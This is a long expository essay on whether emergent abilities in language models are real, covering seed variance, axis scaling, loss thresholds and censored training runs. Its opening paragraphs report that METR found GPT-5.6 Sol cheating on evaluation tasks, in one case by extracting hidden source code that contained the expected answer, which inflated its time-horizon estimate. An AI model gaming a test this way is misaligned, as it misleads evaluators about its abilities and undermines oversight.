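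Running each task six times helps less than having six times as many tasks, because repeated runs of the same task often give the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a horizon estimate can depend on a few long tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (with an interval from 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the affected attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no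 data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Depending on the scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is either about twice January's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 or more than fifty times it. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Someone who saw only the higher estimate might conclude that AI had made a sudden leap.

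### One run per size

More test questions make the measurement of one trained model more precise, but training the same model again with another random seed might give a different result. Most scaling graphs, including the one for GPT-3's arithmetic, show a single run at each size.

Suppose that a training run either learns a task and scores 90% or fails and scores zero, and that the chance of learning it rises steadily with model size.

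| Relative size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 0% and 90% equally |
| 8 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average score rises in a straight line, but a developer who trains one model per size sees only scores of 0 or 90. There is a 57% chance that all the failures come at the smaller sizes and all the successes at the larger ones, which makes the graph show a perfect threshold. The threshold's position is largely luck, and two developers who each get such a graph will find the threshold at the same size only 29% of the time. There is also a 41% chance that the score drops at some larger size, which might look as if models lose the ability as they grow.

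Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each sum starting with the last digit and received hints about which digits belonged together. The researchers varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads (components of the attention mechanism) per layer. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their seeds.

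At many model sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one low and one high. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs changed gradually there. In a similar experiment, 250 models per size learned to count from one number to another. Zhao and colleagues could draw either a smooth curve or a sudden jump for the same task and training settings by choosing which seeds to plot.

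The counting task also produced a U-shaped curve. As the models got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered, even though the successful runs kept improving. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded at intermediate widths. Averaging over seeds can therefore create a misleading curve too, so a graph should show the individual runs or the share that succeeded.

Because exact match could by itself produce two clusters on such long sums, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. They took the highest token loss in each sum and averaged it over all sums. The two clusters remained. One badly predicted digit among forty affects this score much more than the usual average over tokens, but the score has no cutoff that could split a single cluster in two.

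### Clusters in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, with random numbers. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and repeated this with up to 80 different sets of random numbers.

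When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score for guessing. When the MMLU share was above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so with only 10%. The loss on the answers also formed clusters, and a statistical test confirmed that the smaller model's results at 10% had more than one peak. The loss on the training text had a single smooth peak.

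Much of this split comes from whether models answered in the required format. Models in the lower cluster failed to give a valid answer, while those in the upper cluster at least picked an option. Only the models clearly above 25% had recovered some of their knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that learning to answer in a required format can depend on the seed, but it provides less evidence about the knowledge MMLU is meant to test.

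In the last experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary. Zhao and colleagues tested 80 seeds per setting on sentences where the two rules give different results. With three layers, most models scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored zero, so the larger models followed one rule more consistently, but for some it was the wrong rule.

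*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) suggests that results vary less between seeds in ordinary training. It added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, bringing the number of seeds to ten at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On the four benchmarks where all sizes beat chance, accuracy at the end of training was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in the loss during training.

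But the stable averages hide differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of models that differed only in their seeds, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, agreement settled at about 0.5. Two runs can reach the same benchmark score while getting different questions right. The score on a benchmark that draws on many skills can remain stable even if each skill depends partly on luck.

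### When a single run learns a task

Researchers can also use the ten Pythia seeds to measure when each run acquires a skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* does this for simple tasks, each represented by a single prompt. In one task, the prompt contains a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last token, and the model has to supply the missing token. The paper counts the task as solved if the correct token is the model's most probable continuation at the end of training.

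For every successful run, the researchers looked for the point of emergence, the first checkpoint with the correct answer. They used a binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then repeats the process in the earlier half if the answer is right or the later half if it is wrong. This takes about eight tests for 154 checkpoints. The search works only if a model keeps the ability once it has it, and the researchers report that this held in practice.

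Some of the smaller models never solved the copying task, although a few might have with longer training. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, but runs of the same size varied widely in when they learned it.

The researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), their own summary of the work, describes one 410-million-parameter run in which this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a very short interval. Probability has no cutoff, so the mirage argument about threshold scores doesn't apply. Progress can still be hard to see while the probability is near zero, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on an ordinary axis but reduces the loss by 4.6. But such gradual progress can't explain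 the final jump, because even if the probability had already reached 5%, the loss would have had to fall by about 2.5 in that interval. The later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of the run.

### What the models learn at the jump

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. They copied one head's attention pattern at a time from the later model into the earlier one, without changing the earlier model's weights, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Copying the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the place in the first string to copy from. Given the right attention patterns, the earlier model could already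 do most of the rest of the computation.

The same approach worked for three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. But different prompts for the same task could have different points of emergence. For pairs of copying prompts, 23% of the heads that were most effective for either prompt were most effective for both, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. A test with many prompts may therefore show a more gradual rise than any single prompt does.

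Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for natural language, so the researchers also built artificial tasks for which the ideal pattern was known. One was a parity task like Barak's, in which each output bit depended on three particular input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops, one for each output bit, as heads learned to attend to the relevant inputs. When the researchers pushed attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the models learned the task almost immediately. With the total width fixed, many small heads did better than a few large ones, which suggests that the heads search for the pattern in parallel. This could explain why larger language models, which have more heads, succeed earlier and more often. The researchers have not shown this for models above 410 million parameters or for more sophisticated abilities.

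### Evidence against both sides

In these experiments, a jump often remains when researchers replace a threshold score with a continuous one, although Schaeffer and colleagues expect it to disappear. Runs of the same size fall into separate clusters when scored by loss, and a single run can go from near failure to success between two neighbouring checkpoints. A developer could measure every probability perfectly and still not know whether the next run will learn the task.

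The results count equally against the view that an ability becomes available at a particular size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a minimum capacity. In the addition task, successful runs suddenly appeared once models had three layers, or two heads per layer, but models had to be larger before most runs succeeded. Researchers who plotted one run per size would therefore tend to place the threshold too high and wrongly conclude that smaller models cannot learn the task.

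Even the minimum capacity depends on the number of runs. If a fraction s of runs succeed, the chance of seeing no success in m runs is (1 − s)^m, the same formula as for test questions. With a success rate of 1%, there is still a 13% chance of seeing no success in 200 runs, so an ability that seems out of reach at one size may only be rare. The counting task offers firmer evidence of a real limit, because single-layer models failed on longer sequences however wide they were.

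The same calculation applies to a developer who trains one small model to check for a harmful ability. If 20% of runs at that size acquire the ability, the developer has an 80% chance of missing it with one run and an 11% chance of missing it with ten. Nobody knows the corresponding percentages for models the size of GPT-3, and measuring them directly would mean paying for another full training run for each new seed.

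## What the curve is plotted against

Suppose a model's score rises at a constant rate from 0 to 100% over 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia run. Equal distances stand for equal numbers of steps on a linear axis and for equal multiples on a logarithmic axis, so the logarithmic axis gives the stretch from 143 to 1,430 steps the same width as the stretch from 14,300 to 143,000. The table gives the score at four evenly spaced points on each axis.

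| Position on the axis | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | Step 0: 0% | Step 143: 0.1% |
| One third | Step 47,667: 33% | Step 1,430: 1% |
| Two thirds | Step 95,333: 67% | Step 14,300: 10% |
| Right end | Step 143,000: 100% | Step 143,000: 100% |

The logarithmic graph is a hockey stick, although the model gains exactly as much in its first thousand steps as in its last.

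A curve can also look gradual on a logarithmic axis and sudden on a linear one. For example, a score that equals t/(t + 1,000) at step t rises gradually on a logarithmic axis, from 9% at step 100 to 91% at step 10,000. On a linear axis, it reaches 91% within the first 7% of the graph's width, so the rise looks nearly vertical.

A simple rule connects the two slopes (with natural logarithms):

slope on a logarithmic axis = t × slope on a linear axis

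Late changes look steeper on a logarithmic axis than early changes of the same length in steps. A change that takes 1,000 steps is about 70 times narrower on that axis if it begins at step 100,000 than if it begins at step 1,000, while on a linear axis its width is the same. But changing the axis can't turn a flat stretch into a slope or close a real break in the curve. The flat part before a rise is therefore better evidence of emergence than the steepness of the rise, provided the test is fine enough to show that the curve really is flat there.

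Graphs of emergence with scale usually have a logarithmic axis, because the models span several powers of ten in size. On a linear axis, GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition lie close to a straight line. A line from zero to the largest model's 80.4% passes through 6.0% at 13 billion parameters, where the actual score was 8.4%, and through 3.1% at 6.7 billion, where it was 0.9%. The five smaller models are within half a percentage point of the line. This doesn't prove steady growth, since seven of the eight models are in the first 8% of the axis, and the score rose ninefold when the size roughly doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion. But accuracy that grew in proportion to size would have produced much the same curve on a logarithmic axis, nearly flat at first and then rising steeply.

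*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to continue several interleaved number sequences, each marked with its own label. Its squared error within the first sequence fell gradually during training. Predicting the first value after a repeated label requires recalling the right sequence, and the error on that value stayed high for more than 10 million training examples. It then dropped at about 15 million examples with one earlier sequence in the prompt and about 25 million with five. The recall graph's logarithmic axes make such late drops look steeper, but they can't account for the long plateau.

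### A transition on a linear axis

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a sudden change on a linear axis, so that logarithmic scaling could not be the cause. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds, and sampled text from it over 600 epochs. An epoch is normally one pass through the training text, though the paper also calls it a step. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of the output changed together. The average length of correct words (those that occur in the training text) rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

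Twenty epochs are about 3% of the run and would take up even less of the width on a logarithmic axis, so a change that fast would look sudden on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Other changes took longer. The number of different correct words grew faster between steps 250 and 400, a quarter of the run.

The scoring is a bigger problem than the axis. Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous, but they are based on counts of whole words, each either correct or incorrect. For their main statistic, they divide the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. They interpret a ratio near 1 as random scatter and a lower ratio as regular use. For correct words, the ratio started near 1 and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1.

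But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. A rising share of correct words would therefore produce both trends even if regularity did not change, but it would not explain the brief reversal that Hong and Hong saw during the transition.

The training and validation losses showed nothing unusual at that point. Hong and Hong conclude that a real reorganisation took place without showing up in the loss. But if the mirage argument is right, we would also expect a smooth loss alongside a jump in a score that requires whole words. Deciding between the two readings would require measuring the model's internals. Hong and Hong also acknowledge testing only one model size and one dataset.

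### Onset and slope on a logarithmic axis

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured an internal change directly. A 1-back attention head directs attention from each token to the one just before it. Trott followed the strongest such head in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The measurements cover 16 checkpoints, twelve at or before step 1,000 and four in the remaining 142,000 steps.

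At every model size, 1-back attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A curve that used only the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95% of the variation.

Model size explained some of the remaining differences. Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper slope and a higher peak. Trott defined the onset as the first step at which attention rose by more than a threshold amount per unit of log step, averaged over a range of thresholds. Trott calculated the slope by fitting a straight line to attention against log step over the whole run.

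Model size has only a small effect on onset. If Trott's coefficient relates the logarithm of onset to the logarithm of size, onset comes about a third earlier in a model ten times larger, and going from 14 to 410 million parameters brings it forward by somewhat less than half. Neighbouring checkpoints in this part of the run are about a factor of two apart, so even the shift across that full range is smaller than one gap between checkpoints. It is visible only in an average over many seeds and thresholds.

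A logarithmic axis also makes a later rise look steeper. Trott's larger models rose earlier and even so had steeper slopes, so their slopes should be steeper on a linear axis as well. But a line fitted over the whole run also becomes steeper when the peak is higher, so we can't conclude from Trott's slopes that the rise itself took less time. Dividing time by run length wouldn't change this, because all Pythia runs have the same length.

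*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* likewise found that larger Pythia models learn simple tasks earlier on average. This may be because a larger model has a lower loss after the same number of tokens. If abilities depend on how far the loss has fallen, they will appear earlier in larger models even if size has no separate effect.

### Pretraining loss in place of size

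Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this idea by using pretraining loss as the horizontal axis. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and evaluated checkpoints during training. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each from scratch, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text.

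The team tested the models on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against training compute, models of different sizes formed separate curves on most tasks. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for each task fell on a single curve, regardless of model size.

Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese set of exam questions), and the GSM8K mathematics word problems in English and in Chinese.

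These results weaken the claim that size itself brings about the ability. A 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens stayed near chance on all four datasets, whereas a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens did not. Du and colleagues also show how a loss threshold turns into a size threshold. For a fixed number of training tokens, they write the loss of a model with N parameters as

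L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that even an unlimited model would have, and N₀ and α are constants. If the ability appears once the loss falls below η, the smallest model that has it is of size

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With η = 2.2 and invented values of α = 0.25 and L∞ = 1.7, the threshold is 16 N₀. If more training data lowers L∞ to 1.6, the threshold drops to 7.7 N₀. In this example, training longer roughly halves the model size at which the ability "emerges", while the loss at which it emerges stays at 2.2.

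Du and colleagues redefine emergent abilities as those that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This places the threshold in loss instead of size but doesn't explain it. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, so we can't use it to identify what a model learned at a loss of 2.2 that made exam questions solvable. Loss measures progress in training better than size does, but these experiments don't show that lower loss causes the ability.

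### Does the threshold survive a continuous score?

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then rose. The Brier score was already improving before that point.

They argue that this early improvement isn't progress on the questions. Their version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the options. A model that always puts 100% on option A averages 1.5 on four-option questions, and one that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, though neither uses the question. Until the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

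This matters for the LaMDA result, in which Schaeffer and colleagues made several jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that those scores were divided by the number of options, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the task, and only the largest model did better than that. On this reading, the smaller models were learning to spread their guesses evenly across the options, and the smooth curve hid a jump in the ability to answer.

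Du and colleagues suggest that question difficulty explains why MMLU scores have a flat stretch while scores on RACE, a reading test, improved from the start. The multiple-choice format doesn't explain the difference, because it is nearly the same in both tests. Too few questions is also an unlikely cause, because MMLU has 14,042, which limits chance variation in a guesser's score to about 0.4 percentage points.

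The case is weaker for the mathematics problems. The continuous scores cover only the two exam datasets, and GSM8K gives credit only for a correct final answer, so its threshold could still come from the scoring. Even on the exams, the graphs show a bend followed by a gradual climb rather than a sudden leap.

### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Du and colleagues also looked at two model families trained by others. They read the losses and scores of Meta's LLaMA models off published graphs, and on each task most of the points fell on one curve, apart from those early in the 65-billion-parameter run. The Pythia results also fell on one curve for each of six tasks, but even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so the suite can't be used to test the thresholds.

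Later work supports the general link between loss and performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 language models on 12 benchmarks, in which scores correlated with bits per character at about −0.95. Bits per character measures loss per character instead of per token, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. The correlation doesn't establish a threshold, though, because a smooth relation would produce it too.

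*LLMs on the Line* (2025) extends the link to a different architecture. It compared Llama models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which are not, after about 8 billion tokens of the same training data. Models with similar pretraining loss also had similar losses on test tasks. But the choice of training data strongly affected how the two losses were related. So a loss threshold of 2.2 on one corpus may not be 2.2 on another, as Du and colleagues also acknowledge.

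The clearest counterexample is in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, but processes each token with only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without adding computation per token. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens.

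Adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss. As it fell, performance improved on trivia questions and on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. On GSM8K, the loss on the correct answers fell at first and then rose, even as the pretraining loss continued to fall. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

These results conflict with the idea that each ability has a single loss threshold. A model can have a lower pretraining loss than another and still be worse at mathematics. Exact-match scoring is not the reason, because the gap also appears in a continuous score on the answers. Du and colleagues excluded mixture-of-experts models from their claim, but Nakamura and colleagues note that leading models now commonly use this design. They also found similar gaps when they changed the learning rate or the initial weights. Loss is a good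 common axis for models built and trained in nearly the same way, but it is less reliable for models that differ more.

### What stays fixed as models grow

A graph of ability against model size also depends on what the developer keeps constant. All eight GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, which is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 1.7 for the largest. If each model had instead trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a 15-billion-parameter model would still get 300 billion tokens, but smaller models would get fewer and larger ones more. The small models would then do worse and the large ones better, so ability would probably rise more steeply with size.

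Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that such choices can even change the direction of a trend. They studied models trained on the same text several times. Loss on new text falls with additional epochs at first, but eventually rises. They trained a separate model for each number of epochs, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended when its run did.

| Kept constant as size grows | Model sizes | Result |
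|---|---|---|
| Unique text: 1 billion tokens | 127 million to 2 billion | Best number of epochs falls from 15.3 to 3.6 |
| Unique text per parameter: 2.5 tokens | 23 million to 1.2 billion | Best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text |
| Total training per parameter: 20 tokens, half from a subset repeated eight times | 45 million to 1.2 billion | Harm from repetition falls by a third on web text |

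The apparent effect of model size on tolerance for repetition differs across the three designs. In the first, the five models, from smallest to largest, reached their lowest loss after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 epochs. Taken alone, these numbers suggest that larger models tolerate less repetition. In the second, size makes almost no difference on web text, though on program code the best number of epochs falls slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5. In the third, repetition harms larger models less.

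Chai and Xiong explain the different trends with one quantity, the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter:

z = (R − 1) × N/U

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The harm, measured against training on the same amount of fresh text, grows roughly in proportion to z. For four epochs on a billion unique tokens, z is about 0.4 for a model with 127 million parameters and 6 for one with 2 billion. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, it is about 1.2 at every size. (The exact formula also counts the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a larger share of small models. This is why larger models do slightly better in the third design.)

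The same quantity helps to reconcile earlier studies. One found that four epochs on the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, while another found that repetition hurts larger models more. The evidence is limited because the models are small and Chai and Xiong measured loss rather than abilities. They also trained without weight decay, a common technique that reduces the harm from repetition, so the numbers may differ in other set-ups.

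One result from their first design could pass for emergence with scale. After 32 epochs on the same billion tokens, only the models with 1 and 2 billion parameters had a higher loss than after a single epoch. On a graph against model size, this harm would seem to appear at a billion parameters. By Chai and Xiong's formula, doubling the amount of unique text would roughly double the size at which the harm appears.

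## Runs that end before the change

A model may lack an ability only because its training stopped too early. Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event of interest. When a medical trial closes after five years, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived for at least that long. Likewise, when a finished model fails a task, we know only that it did not learn the task during that run. On a graph of ability against model size, a model that would have learned the task with more training appears at zero, as does one that could never have learned it.

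### A size threshold made by the budget

In an invented example, a change always comes after 5 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size, and the developer trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly Chinchilla's ratio. The last column shows what would happen if every model got 300 billion tokens instead.

| Parameters | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Change comes at | Change comes at, with 300 billion tokens |
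|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | Not seen | 1.7% of the run |
| 250 million | 5 billion | The last step | 1.7% of the run |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 25% of the run | 1.7% of the run |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.5% of the run | 1.7% of the run |

With 20 tokens per parameter, the ability seems to emerge at 250 million parameters. That threshold is 5 billion tokens divided by 20, so with 40 tokens per parameter it would fall to 125 million. A continuous score or a longer test wouldn't remove the threshold, because the 100-million-parameter model lacks the ability when its training ends. But this doesn't show that the model is too small to learn it.

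The falling percentages are misleading too. Two models, one ten times larger than the other, both change after 5 billion tokens. The larger model's run is ten times longer, so the change comes at 2.5% of its run rather than 25%, which looks like faster learning. Plotted against model size on logarithmic axes, these fractions lie on a straight line, so they could easily be mistaken for a scaling law.

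### The timing of induction heads

At least one real change, the formation of induction heads, comes close to this pattern. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) studied when these heads form in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They gave each checkpoint a random string of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly the checkpoint's best head attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. They then fitted three joined straight lines to this score over training, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The onset is where the first two lines meet.

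The researchers trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each. They varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences in each step) and the context size C (the length of each sequence in tokens). With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and found that

steps to onset ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero (p = 0.966), but the 95% confidence interval includes effects ranging from a model ten times larger forming the heads about a quarter earlier to forming them about a third later. Trott's estimate for 1-back heads, about a third earlier, lies just outside that range. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes from only four Pythia runs, whose checkpoints at this stage are a factor of two apart.

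For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. That is 0.3% of a Pythia run, so models of every size have plenty of time to form induction heads. If the Pythia team had used the same batches but only 20 tokens per parameter, training for models below about 40 million parameters would have ended before the heads formed, and induction heads would have seemed to require a minimum model size.

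The 5 billion tokens in the invented example would also depend on training settings such as batch size. By the formula, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 divides the number of steps to onset by 3.6 but multiplies the number of tokens by almost nine. If the formula also holds beyond the batches tested, doubling both Pythia's batch size and its context size would move the onset to 1.7 billion tokens. A run of a billion tokens, the length Aoyama and colleagues used for their own models, would end before then.

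Some absences in the study are probably real. No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. For the 16-token case, the formula would put the onset at under 10 million tokens, and the run continued for 100 times longer than that, so it is unlikely that the heads were simply late. The researchers suspect that such short contexts contain too few repeated patterns to learn from.

Observation can also start too late. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the first saved checkpoint of OLMo, another open family of language models, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. Anyone who studied only those checkpoints would see the heads from the start and could not tell when they formed.

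### A change that can come at any time

Induction heads formed at similar times in the three seeds that the researchers compared. Other changes vary much more from run to run, and the simplest way to describe them is with a constant rate. Suppose a run that hasn't changed yet always has the same chance of changing in the next short stretch of training. If the rate is h per billion tokens, and we divide T billion tokens into n short stretches, the chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − hT/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−hT), so

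chance of a change by time T = 1 − exp(−hT)

The next table again uses 20 tokens per parameter. It gives every model size the same invented rate of 0.1 per billion tokens, so the average wait for the change is 10 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens (T) | hT | Runs that show the change | Average time of the change in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.5 billion | 0.05 | 5% | 0.25 billion tokens |
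| 200 million | 4 billion | 0.4 | 33% | 1.9 billion tokens |
| 800 million | 16 billion | 1.6 | 80% | 6.0 billion tokens |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 3.2 | 96% | 8.6 billion tokens |

The share of successful runs climbs from almost none to almost all, even though no model is better at learning than any other. The climb takes a 64-fold increase in model size, so it is more gradual than in the 5-billion-token case. The budget creates a threshold whose sharpness depends on how much the timing varies between runs.

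The last column shows a second error, in the opposite direction. Among the runs that do change, the smallest models seem to need far fewer tokens than the largest, because only early changes fit into a short run. Someone who averaged only these runs would conclude that small models learn the task about 35 times sooner.

### Failed runs that were only late

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, argues that a common way of comparing network designs suffers from this kind of censoring. Aquino-Michaels trained a recurrent network with only about 78,000 parameters. A recurrent network processes a sequence one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. This one had to learn key-value pairs from a sequence in which 80% of the tokens were distractions, and give the right value when a key came up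 again.

Accuracy stays near 3% for hundreds or thousands of steps and then rises sharply, usually to above 90%. Researchers comparing designs on such tasks typically report the share of runs that solved the task by a fixed step. Aquino-Michaels trained the same 16 seeds under each of three learning-rate schedules and counted the solved runs at step 2,000.

| Learning rate | Runs solved by step 2,000 |
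|---|---|
| Falls over a scheduled 2,000 steps | 3 of 16 |
| Falls over a scheduled 4,000 steps | 11 of 16 |
| Stays constant | 8 of 16 |

All the runs had taken the same number of steps, so the differences come from the schedule. A run scheduled to end at step 2,000 stops before some changes can happen, and its shrinking learning rate also makes a change less likely before then. When the rate h varies during a run, the area under its curve replaces hT in the formula. The solved shares correspond to areas of about 0.2 for the short schedule and 1.2 for the longer one. Two more runs under the longer schedule solved the task by step 4,000. With a constant learning rate, another five were already at 57 to 70% accuracy when training stopped.

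The study began as a check on a blog post that proposed a change to the network's memory. The change processes the memory's contents before the network uses them, so that stored items interfere less with each other. Under the original 2,000-step schedule, it raised the number of solved runs from three to nine. Keeping the learning rate constant instead raised it to eight. The data can't distinguish the two fixes, but with 16 runs each, even a fourfold difference in the rate at which runs solve the task could have gone unnoticed. The memory change also makes each step about six times slower. In the time it needs for 2,000 steps, the plain network with a constant learning rate can take 12,000, and with that many steps it solved the task in 14 of 16 runs.

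The modification still has a real effect. With the 4,000-step schedule, all 16 modified runs succeeded, compared with 13 plain ones. From another 144 runs with constant learning rates and tasks of varying difficulty, Aquino-Michaels estimated that the modification multiplies the rate of change by 6.4 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 11.7).

Even if the multiplier is constant, it can raise the share of solved runs much more on a hard task than on an easy one. If hT is 3.2 for the plain network, 96% of its runs already succeed, which leaves little room to improve. Multiplying hT by 6.4 raises the share from 39% to 96% if hT starts at 0.5, and from 6% to 33% if it starts at 0.0625. In an earlier analysis of runs with falling learning rates, the multiplier itself seemed to grow with difficulty. This growth disappeared when learning rates were constant, and Aquino-Michaels attributes the earlier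 pattern to censoring.

The failed networks had also stored much of the information but had not learned to retrieve it. A linear decoder could recover about 52% of the stored values directly from their memory, compared with about 5% when it was given the wrong key. The study tested one small design on one artificial task and did not vary model size. It shows how much a fixed training budget can distort a comparison, but not that any known case of emergence with scale arose this way.

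### Larger models that change later

Giving every model the same number of tokens solves the problem in the 5-billion-token example, but it creates another if larger models need more training before they change. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports a possible case in Pythia.

They tested whether a model's recent weight changes predict its next ones. For each row of the weight matrices that drive attention, they measured the part of its movement over the next five checkpoints that lay outside the directions of its last five updates. They counted a row as predictable if this part was less than 70% as long as the whole movement. The onset is the first measurement at which more than 5% of the rows in some layer are predictable, provided this also holds at the next two measurements. Measurements are 4,000 steps apart.

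| Parameters | Onset (step) | Highest share of predictable rows in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 20,000 | 42% |
| 160 million | 20,000 | 33% |
| 410 million | 48,000 | 43% |
| 1.4 billion | Not by 129,000 | 3%, still rising |

The measurements end at step 129,000 of 143,000. In the largest model, the share of predictable rows had begun to rise at about step 100,000, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as "a window-edge case rather than a negative reading". A table that recorded only presence or absence would make this model seem to lack a structure that the smaller ones have. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the share stayed below 0.4% throughout, with no sign that the change was coming. Wang and colleagues exclude that model from comparisons between sizes because it has a different numerical format, unusually few layers and a faulty checkpoint.

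The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the 70-million-parameter model but only 210 for the one with 1.4 billion. To choose a fair budget for each size, a researcher would need to know how model size affects when the change occurs, which is usually what they are trying to find out.

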